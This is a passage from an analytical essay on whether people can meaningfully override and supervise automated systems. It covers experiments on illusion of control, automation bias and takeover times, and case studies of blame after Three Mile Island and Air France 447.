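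A third explanation comes from *The Illusion of Control*, in which the psychologist Ellen Langer (1975) used that phrase for an expectation of success higher than the real odds justify. She predicted that features of skilled activities, such as choice, competition and familiarity, would make people overconfident even in games of chance. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, recount the best-known experiment, in which people who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted $8.67 to sell it back, while people who had received one at random wanted $1.96. By analogy, a forecaster might overrate a prediction simply because they helped make it.

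Later research has weakened this explanation. The 2015 blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* quotes a 1995 paper whose four attempts to reproduce the lottery result and related findings all failed. A high price for a ticket also need not show overconfidence. Bar-Hillel and Neter offered students a small payment to swap one lottery ticket for another, and fewer than half agreed, whereas over 90 per cent agreed to swap pens. Their controls ruled out that students overrated their own ticket's chances. The students wanted to avoid the regret of seeing a ticket they had given away win.

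Simmons, who had also worked on the adjustable forecasts, then ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021). Choosing between equivalent options rarely made people feel more likely to succeed. When it seemed to, the cause was a belief they already held, such as that the middle ticket was lucky. Monson and colleagues repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people, who knew that a dollar was equally likely to be in any of three boxes. Of those who chose a box, 22.0 per cent still gave unequal odds, as did 22.2 per cent of those who received one at random.

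Having a choice therefore does little by itself to make people think they will win. Forecasting differs from a lottery because skill can affect the result and an adjustment changes the forecast, but the ratings that Dietvorst and colleagues collected after the first round of their third experiment show a similar pattern. People who could adjust the model were clearly more satisfied with their method than those who could not, but only slightly more confident that it had performed well, and that difference was not statistically significant. They seem to have liked having control more than they believed it improved their forecasts.

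### When correcting a system lowers opinions of it

Letting people adjust a system if they wish may make them more willing to accept it, but constantly requiring them to fix its mistakes could make them less willing. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, showed 107 people images in which a program had supposedly marked human faces. The program was right 80 per cent of the time in each of three rounds. Some participants only said whether each result was correct. Those who also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones gave a more negative account of how the system had changed, although it had not changed.

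In this experiment, neither trust nor estimated accuracy differed significantly between the two groups, although according to the paper's abstract, corrective feedback lowered both. An earlier study by the same team found both effects, but the new analysis reuses some of that study's data, so the evidence for a loss of trust is modest. Honeycutt and colleagues think people remember errors better after spending time repairing them.

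Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants corrected its list of the most relevant words. Their corrections had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy, and every group thought the program had improved, although its accuracy again stayed at 80 per cent. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that choosing relevant words feels like teaching a system one's own view, whereas a missed face is clearly a mistake. That is plausible, but the comparison is between separate experiments that also differed in material and length.

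### Control that does nothing

If two percentile points satisfy people as well as ten, a company might wonder whether it needs to give them any real control, or could install an override with no connection to the system. Honeycutt and colleagues did something similar when they told some participants that the program was learning from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. In the face experiment, these participants leaned towards believing that the program used their feedback correctly, with an average rating of 4.7 out of 7. The belief made no significant difference to their trust or to how accurate they thought the program was.

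The ethical objection to a fake override is that it wins people's agreement by deceiving them. A fake override can also cause harm directly. A triage nurse who enters a level 2 on a screen that ignores the entry will turn to the next patient, believing help is on its way to the first. Without an override, the nurse would have known to call a doctor.

Deception may also fail to win acceptance once people notice it. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams in which people lost trust in a decision-making process that invited their views and then ignored them. They also cite a finding that users who see no result from their feedback can end up more frustrated than if they had never been able to give it.

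Defenders of the acceptance view reply that limited control is still real control. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants exactly how far they could move each forecast and had them type out a sentence describing the rule. Every adjustment changed the forecast that determined their pay. Participants who had the option to adjust forecasts made smaller errors and earned larger bonuses on average. The experiments also suggest that designers don't need to lie about how much control they offer, since an openly stated limit of two points attracted almost as many people as a limit of ten.

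This reply answers the charge of lying, but a designer could still state a limit truthfully while counting on users not to work out how little the override lets them change. That did no harm in the forecasting experiments, where the person making the adjustment bore the consequences, whereas at a triage desk the patient bears them. If a hospital lets nurses change the program's ranking by only one level, the nurses may be content, and the limit will stop some bad corrections. But if the program places a patient with internal bleeding at level 4, a nurse can raise the patient only to level 3, and the patient will still have to wait.

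Limits tight enough to stop users from making a good model's forecasts worse may therefore also stop an override from working as a safeguard. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that tight limits may not help when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. Their earlier draft cites a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments to computer forecasts reduced error, but small adjustments did not help.

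## The case that people cannot supervise automation reliably

An override corrects an error only if the operator notices it in time and can do better than the system. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, argue that automation makes operators worse at both. They think almost everyone is bad at supervising a machine that rarely fails, so hiring more careful operators would not solve the problem.

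### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they can automate only the parts they know how to specify. The operator is left with the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong. Because the machine now does the easy work, operators lose the practice that prepared them for the hard cases.

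An experienced plant operator can change a temperature with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too much and overshoots again. After years of only watching, the expert may perform like a beginner. On taking over, they may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. A plant that needs manual control is also probably behaving abnormally, which takes more skill than usual to handle.

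Knowledge also fades. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have that experience.

Bainbridge also argued that monitoring a computer's decisions is "an impossible task" for the operator. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company automated the decision because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why anyone should trust human judgement about the result.

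Bainbridge's conclusion is too strong when the operator has information the computer lacks, as a triage nurse at the bedside sometimes does. It holds for errors the computer makes with the information it has.

### Why operators stop being ready

Watching for rare events is tiring. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's experiments, published in 1950, as proof that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell by 10 to 15 per cent in the first half-hour and more slowly after that, a smaller decline than Bainbridge's claim suggests. Making people write down readings may not help much. Bainbridge observed that they can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

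Operators also need situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what the system is doing and what is likely to happen next. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to respond to an alarm within seconds cannot prepare this way. Automation can also hide a gradual failure by compensating for it, so that the readings look normal until it can no longer compensate. The operator then takes over a system that is already close to its limits.

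The evidence that automation erodes skill is mixed. *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (Inside Science, 2014) reports research by the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner indicating that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking they need in unexpected situations. Casner's team tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound, while they had more trouble tracking their position without a map display and working out what to do next. Bainbridge had expected both kinds of skill to fade.

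*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. Doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the fall.

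Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Beginners may never acquire the skills that supervision requires, because the agent does the work they would have learned from.

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed many of these failures to how operators divide their attention. An operator with several tasks attends most to whatever seems to need it, and a machine that has worked well for hours seems to need little attention. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency (checking the machine too rarely) and automation bias both come from this shift of attention, and that each uneventful hour reinforces it.

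In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while a program monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the program's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who only had to monitor the engines caught nearly all the failures.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a review that also found automation bias among people with a single task, such as looking for cancer on a scan, so competition between tasks cannot be the whole explanation. The paper distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which the operator follows the machine without looking at evidence that contradicts it, from a strong form, in which the operator follows the machine despite having seen that evidence. A reminder to check the instruments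 might prevent the weak form, but would do little for someone who has already checked them and trusts the machine more.

### The cockpit experiments

The best-known result comes from *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), a NASA flight simulator study. During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75 per cent of pilots with that checklist complied, while 25 per cent of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

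These percentages are probably based on very few people. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes what seems to be the same simulation, in which twelve crews from one airline tested a paper checklist and two electronic ones. If each crew used only one type, there were about four crews per type, and the result amounts to three crews against one, a gap that chance could easily produce.

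A later trial used simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays like those of a Boeing 747-400. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

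In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in computerised cockpits. When explaining their decisions, some pilots "remembered" warning signs they had expected but which had never appeared. Pilots' accounts may therefore be unreliable evidence of how carefully they checked a computer's advice.

The larger experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999 compared people with and without a computer aid. Skitka describes the method in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. For half of them, the aid announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges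 and map were always right.

The aid was silent about six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions about six others. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events on which it was silent (omission errors), compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions (commission errors). Almost a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

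Overall, though, students did better with the aid than without it. The table gives the average number of correct responses. When the aid did not flag an event, any response counted as correct because it showed that the student had noticed it.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
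| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6.0, implied by the total |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students gave about eleven more correct responses on the events where it worked and about six fewer on the events where it failed. If they had behaved the same way at other failure rates, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on about a fifth of events. This calculation gives every event equal weight, but in a real cockpit one missed fire could matter more than many routine reports.

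The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44) and commission (0.66). The students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had done rather than what had caused it.

### Taking over a car

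A driver may have only seconds to work out what is wrong, compared with the minutes a pilot often has at cruising altitude. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers took to resume control. The average was 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 70 miles per hour travels about 85 metres. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road, and faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment.

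Average takeover times can hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over at 70 miles per hour when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and at that speed the slowest would have travelled about 800 metres. Some surely chose to take their time, since nothing forced them to hurry. But a car that allows ten seconds for every takeover will leave some drivers unready.

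Drivers can also take the wheel before they have proper control. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over.

Most experiments on takeover times measure how quickly drivers respond to a warning, which the car can give only if it detects that it needs help. If the car makes a mistake it doesn't detect, the driver has to notice the problem before responding. Participants in a simulator also tend to expect something to happen, unlike a commuter whose car has driven the same road without trouble for a year. Takeover times could therefore be longer on real roads than in the experiments.

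### Why better AI can reduce attention

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that people may pay less attention to a good system because checking it is rarely worth the effort. In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter must decide whether a candidate is suitable. An AI gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a number *a* describes how precise the AI is. At *a* = 1 the score is pure noise, and as *a* grows the AI approaches perfect accuracy. If half of all candidates are suitable, the probability that this one is suitable is

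*P* = *s*^(*a*−1) / [*s*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *s*)^(*a*−1)].

The recruiter can go with the likelier answer or investigate, which always reveals the truth but reduces the payoff by *C*. A correct decision is worth 1, so investigating is worthwhile only when *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, where the AI leaves real doubt. A more precise AI pushes *P* towards 0 or 1, so the recruiter investigates less often.

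The next table applies these equations to an investigation cost of 0.1.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Decisions the recruiter leaves to the AI | Errors by the pair per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 |
| 75% | 20% | 10 |
| 85% | 51% | 16 |
| 95% | 84% | 9 |
| 99% | 97% | 2 |

Improving the AI from 75 to 85 per cent accuracy makes the recruiter and AI's joint decisions worse, because the recruiter stops investigating many cases in which the AI is still sometimes wrong. Further improvement eventually makes up for the lost effort. The recruiter behaves rationally throughout, because the time saved matters more to them than the few extra errors, but an employer or a patient harmed by those errors may weigh the two differently.

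In the model, an investigation never leads to a wrong answer, so a recruiter who distrusts the AI too much can only improve the decisions. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this assumption rules out overconfident people who replace good advice with bad judgement. People did this in the forecasting experiments on algorithm aversion.

Dell'Acqua tested the theory by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each. They chose which candidates to interview for a software job, judging them on mathematical ability alone. The résumés described real people who had taken a maths test in an international survey, so Dell'Acqua could score every decision. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

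Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one of three AIs, and they knew how accurate theirs was. They reviewed four résumés alone and eight with their AI, if they had one, and learned after each résumé whether they were right. The results come from the remaining 32 résumés and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The estimates below adjust for differences between the recruiters.

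| AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Correct decisions by recruiters | Time per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| "Bad" | about 75% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| "Good" | about 85% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| "Perfect" | over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters spent far longer on each résumé with the bad AI than with the good one, as the model predicts, and were less likely to follow its advice. The evidence that they also made better decisions is much weaker. The difference of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.5). Dell'Acqua's claim is based on a ten-point scale that also reflected recruiters' confidence, on which the bad AI had a small advantage of borderline significance (*p* between 0.05 and 0.06). More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the bad AI's benefit.

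The recruiters gave the better AIs less attention but still overrode them too often, which also fits poorly with the image of sleeping recruiters. Accepting every recommendation from the good AI would have made them right about 85 per cent of the time, but they were right only 74 per cent of the time. Even with an AI they knew to be almost perfect, they made the wrong decision on about 15 per cent of résumés. The experiment therefore supports the claim that reliable advice makes people look less closely, but it does not show that more overriding would have helped.

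### The paradox of reliability

The more reliable an automated system is, the less ready its operator will be when it fails, because the operator has had less practice, knows less about what the system is doing and has good reason to attend to something else. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most investment in training operators.

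Despite this paradox, a more reliable system can still be safer overall. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and its operator catches 80 per cent of them, so 10 get through. Engineers then cut the errors to 5, and the operator, who now rarely sees one, catches only 20 per cent. Four errors get through instead of 10, but a safety analysis based on the old 80 per cent catch rate would predict only one. Designers who rely on an override need to measure how well people use it with the new system, because the old catch rate may no longer apply.

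Checking a reliable system less can be reasonable, because an operator who stared at the engine gauges for an entire flight would neglect the rest of the aircraft. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it can misrepresent why people make these errors and lead organisations to choose the wrong remedy.

### Training, accountability and practice

Defenders of human supervision reply that organisations can prepare people better. Skitka tested several ways of doing this with 144 students, who flew the same simulator alone or in pairs. Neither telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction had a significant effect on their errors. Adding a second crew member did not help either, although the second person also had arithmetic problems to solve.

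Explaining automation bias to the students worked better. Those who learned about omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many events when the aid was silent. This makes sense, because an operator who receives no instruction has nothing specific to check and no sign that a check is needed. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the wider literature that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias.

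Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that students made fewer such errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In the 1998 study of professional pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors. But they may have been more careful people, so this does not show that an employer could get the same result by threatening to hold pilots responsible.

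Active work has a firmer basis in theory because it maintains both skill and awareness. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy, people who briefly took over an automated monitoring task were better at catching the automation's failures afterwards. The experiment covered only a few short sessions, in which failures were far more common than in a real cockpit, so it did not test whether the benefit would last through months without a failure.

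Each remedy also has a drawback. Working by hand gives up some of the automation's advantage, and a simulator can teach only the faults its designers have thought of. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's idea to training, procedures and design, arguing that these standard solutions can also worsen the problems they are meant to reduce. For example, Bainbridge pointed out that companies train operators to follow written procedures, then rely on their intelligence when something happens that the procedures don't cover.

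Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and should not be left to an operator. She wrote that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

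## The case that the operator is left to take the blame

If people cannot reliably supervise automation, an organisation that gives them the job anyway will sometimes blame them for errors that almost anyone would have made. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that this is a recurring pattern. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technical system at the expense of the nearest operator. After an accident, people still regard the machine as sound and blame the operator for the failure.

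Operators can end up in the crumple zone "accidentally or intentionally", in Elish's words, because ordinary practices can put them there even when nobody is trying to divert blame. Regulators certify an autopilot as a piece of equipment, and it works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over when something goes wrong. If it disconnects on time and the pilots then crash, the autopilot has met its standard, which leaves the pilots as the only part that could have malfunctioned. No certificate covers how well pilots and autopilot work together. Journalists also need an explanation long before investigators have one, and by "human error" they generally mean the operator's error, not the designer's.

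Elish does not expect operators to be blamed after every accident. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer, not the technicians. The technicians could not have known that the machine was malfunctioning, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators are most likely to be blamed after a sudden, widely reported accident in which they seemed able to act and the machine worked as its designers intended.

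### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened to release pressure, both as designed. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it for more than two hours.

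The control panel misled the operators about the leak. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the indicator light showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close, not whether it had closed. No instrument measured the water level around the nuclear fuel. Operators inferred it from the water level in a connected tank, which stayed full while the reactor was losing water. They concluded that there was too much water and cut back the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted.

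The operators had therefore manually overridden a safety system that was working. Other parts of the panel showed signs of the leak, but a shift supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms were always lit in that control room. Elish writes that no indicator showed that workers had left the valves on a backup water supply closed. Operators testified that one of the valves did have a light, but that a maintenance tag was hanging over it.

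Early coverage fits Elish's account. Two weeks after the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story on the nuclear regulator's report began by explaining that the operators could not tell what was happening in the reactor, but it mentioned poor control-room design only at the end.

The official inquiry fits this argument less well. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but said that "operator error" did not explain its fundamental causes. It criticised the operators' training, their procedures and the design of the control room, and attributed these failings to the plant's owner, its suppliers and the regulator. When the commission wrote that the equipment was good enough "except for human failures", it was also referring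 to the people who managed and regulated the plant, though Elish quotes the remark as evidence that the commission, too, stressed the operators' role. The commission publicly rejected the simple explanation of operator error within seven months of the accident, although Elish shows that this explanation survived in popular accounts for decades.

### Air France 447

In *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (Slate, 2016), Elish called the loss of Air France Flight 447 the clearest example of a moral crumple zone. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The captain was resting and two copilots were at the controls when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot needs that measurement, so it disconnected.

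The computers also switched the flight controls to alternate law, a mode without the usual protection against stalls. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The copilots lost the autopilot and the protection against their own mistakes at the same moment, at night and in turbulence. The table is based on the final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency.

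| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One copilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins; the pilot applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returns; the warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
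| About 2 minutes 10 seconds | The pilot lowers the nose and the warning starts again |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ends |

The warning stopped because the computers rejected readings of the wings' angle whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it was silent when the stall was at its worst and sounded when the pilot responded correctly. No message showed that the computers had found conflicting airspeeds. A steering guide on the pilots' displays kept disappearing and returning, and at times indicated that they should raise the nose. Neither copilot had practised flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming.

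The copilots had authority over the aircraft, but poor information, little relevant skill and less than a minute before it left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely. They also made serious errors. Neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure or mentioned the stall warning, which sounded for 54 seconds. The copilot who was not flying noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent, but his colleague's corrections were too small. The BEA listed these errors among the causes, along with the missing training and the lack of a clear display. It concluded that the warning's design and airlines' pilot training could not be relied on to produce the right response.

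When the report came out in 2012, CNN emphasised the pilots' failure to understand what was happening. It explained only later in its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and was already replacing the probes. Air France had modified its first aircraft two days before the crash.

French courts disagreed for years about whether Airbus and Air France were to blame. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, and a trial court acquitted both companies in 2023. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports that the trial court found mistakes by both companies but no proof that these had caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000.

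In *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the Cour d'appel de Paris found that Airbus had not provided a message explaining the failure in its first seconds, had not introduced a suitable stall recovery procedure, had underestimated the danger and had been slow to inform airlines. It found that Air France had not trained crews for the situation or made proper use of their reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. The court rejected the defence that only the pilots' errors had caused the crash.

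The judgment supports Elish's view that fault extended well beyond the cockpit. It also shows that blame can shift from the pilots back to the companies, although this took 17 years and the companies used pilot error as a defence throughout. The president of the victims' association said that the verdict had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The court went further than Elish and found the companies "solely and entirely responsible", as quoted by AFP. That finding is hard to reconcile with the BEA's account of the pilots' errors. Both companies announced appeals, so the argument may continue. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) points out that the ruling contradicts both earlier decisions.

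### Who answered for the autopilot

Elish had already studied the legal history of the autopilot with Tim Hwang in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015). The paper describes how quickly the autopilot took over the work of flying. In 1947 an American military aircraft crossed the Atlantic under the control of a program on punched cards, while most of the crew played cards or read. Elish and Hwang found that American courts fitted autopilots into existing law with little change in who was liable, even though one might have expected the makers of such equipment to become responsible for more of the accidents.

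| Case | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962) | An airliner hit a mountain, allegedly after the crew knocked an unguarded switch | The autopilot's maker won, because its manual had warned of the danger |
| *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968) | A faulty autopilot caused a sudden manoeuvre that injured a passenger | An appeal court required the airline to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable |
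| *Klein v. United States* (1975) | A small aircraft crashed in the turbulence behind a jet | The court blamed the pilot, partly for not using the autopilot |
| *Federal Insurance v. Piper Aircraft* | An autopilot malfunctioned when the pilot needed to disengage it | The aircraft's manufacturer lost |

American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. According to Elish and Hwang, this generally holds whether the pilot uses the autopilot, chooses not to use it or acts on its faulty information. Certification guidance for smaller aircraft assumes that a pilot who has recognised an autopilot malfunction will begin correcting it within three seconds in cruise, or one second during an approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no study that supported either figure.

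These cases show that autopilot makers rarely had to pay, and aviation lawyers confirmed this to Elish and Hwang. The cases are weaker evidence that pilots personally took the blame. In *Nelson* the burden fell on the airline, and Elish and Hwang call the early cases mixed. Manufacturers also benefited because crashes often destroy the evidence a plaintiff needs to prove a defect.

Elish and Hwang add that, according to federal investigators, crew error caused most accidents involving US airlines between 1978 and 1990, even though automation was increasing. Investigators could have reached this finding without being unfair to pilots. Suppose that mechanical faults and crew errors each cause 50 accidents a year, and that better technology cuts these to 10 and 30. Crew error's share of accidents then rises from 50 to 75 per cent, even though crews cause fewer accidents and investigators classify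 every one correctly.

### Accidents chosen in hindsight

Elish chose accidents in which the press had blamed operators and later inquiries had found deeper causes. Such cases can show that moral crumple zones exist, but not how common they are. Estimating that would require a sample of accidents chosen without regard to who got the blame. Experiments avoid this selection problem by varying how much control an operator has and asking observers to assign responsibility.

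The idea is also easy to apply too broadly. Google reported in 2015 that human drivers had caused all 12 accidents involving its self-driving cars, ten of which were rear-end collisions. Elish suggests that the cars may have driven in ways other drivers did not expect, so that those drivers became the crumple zone. This is possible, but she offers no evidence about how the cars were driving. Almost every accident has causes that came before the last person's action, and if that were enough to make blame unfair, it would almost never be fair to blame an operator.

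Elish writes that the actions of the Three Mile Island operators "without a doubt" contributed to the accident, but she claims that they took more blame than their control over events justified. Testing that claim requires some idea of how much blame they deserved. Safety specialists sometimes use a substitution test, in which they ask whether other competent people with the same training, instruments and time would probably have done the same.

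The Three Mile Island operators do well on this test. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. They discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at low power, and avoided serious damage. The result is less clear for the Air France pilots. The BEA found that other crews had repeatedly failed to use the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which suggests a problem with training or design. But those crews did not then stall and crash, so the Air France pilots' subsequent handling of the aircraft is harder to attribute to the system alone.

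### Whether anyone deserves the blame

Elish argues that the wrong person gets blamed, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued in 2004 that for some machines there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed. He reasoned that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict its behaviour. If a triage program retrained itself every night and began giving young women with chest pain too low a priority, for reasons that nobody programmed or could have foreseen, then on Matthias's view it would be unjust to hold the developer or the nurse responsible. He concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

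Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. If the weapon really makes its own choices, its programmers did not determine this choice, and the officer who sent it did not order the bombing. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

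The same accident can involve both a responsibility gap, where nobody deserves the blame, and a moral crumple zone, where the operator receives it anyway. If the public demands that someone answer for a death, the operator is the easiest person to find, even when nobody is at fault. Elish draws a similar connection to Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 work on accountability for computers. Nissenbaum described four obstacles: too many people contribute to a system, everyone treats bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. In Elish's account, operators absorb the responsibility that these obstacles leave unassigned. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) re-examines the four obstacles for machine learning and finds that it adds new difficulties.

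In the accidents Elish examines, blame should have gone elsewhere. These accidents do not involve the kind of gap Matthias described, because the equipment followed fixed rules and people in the companies concerned had been warned of the problems.

Some philosophers deny that learning machines create responsibility gaps. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility takes several forms, including having to explain what happened and having to put it right. Even when nobody deserves punishment for the triage program's error, the hospital can still owe patients an explanation and a remedy. Tigard thinks that people can also hold the machine to account in a limited sense, by correcting or restricting it. Sparrow could reply that his concern is culpability, and that an explanation from the army does not make anyone culpable for killing prisoners.

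Peter Königs (2022) is more cautious. He asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to specify when these occur, since people often remain responsible when they knowingly take a risk with something unpredictable. A hospital that installs a self-retraining program without testing its nightly changes has taken such a risk, even if it could not foresee the particular error. Königs also argues that if a gap did occur, neither its likely consequences nor Sparrow's theory of just war would give much cause for alarm.

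Showing that someone is responsible does not protect the operator, however, because an organisation that insists on holding someone responsible for every failure may blame whoever was on duty.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a person of high enough standing could fill the responsibility gap voluntarily. That person would accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, in return for the prestige of the office. Defenders of the pilot-in-command rule can argue similarly that captains know the terms when they take the job, and that passengers are safer when one person clearly has the final say.

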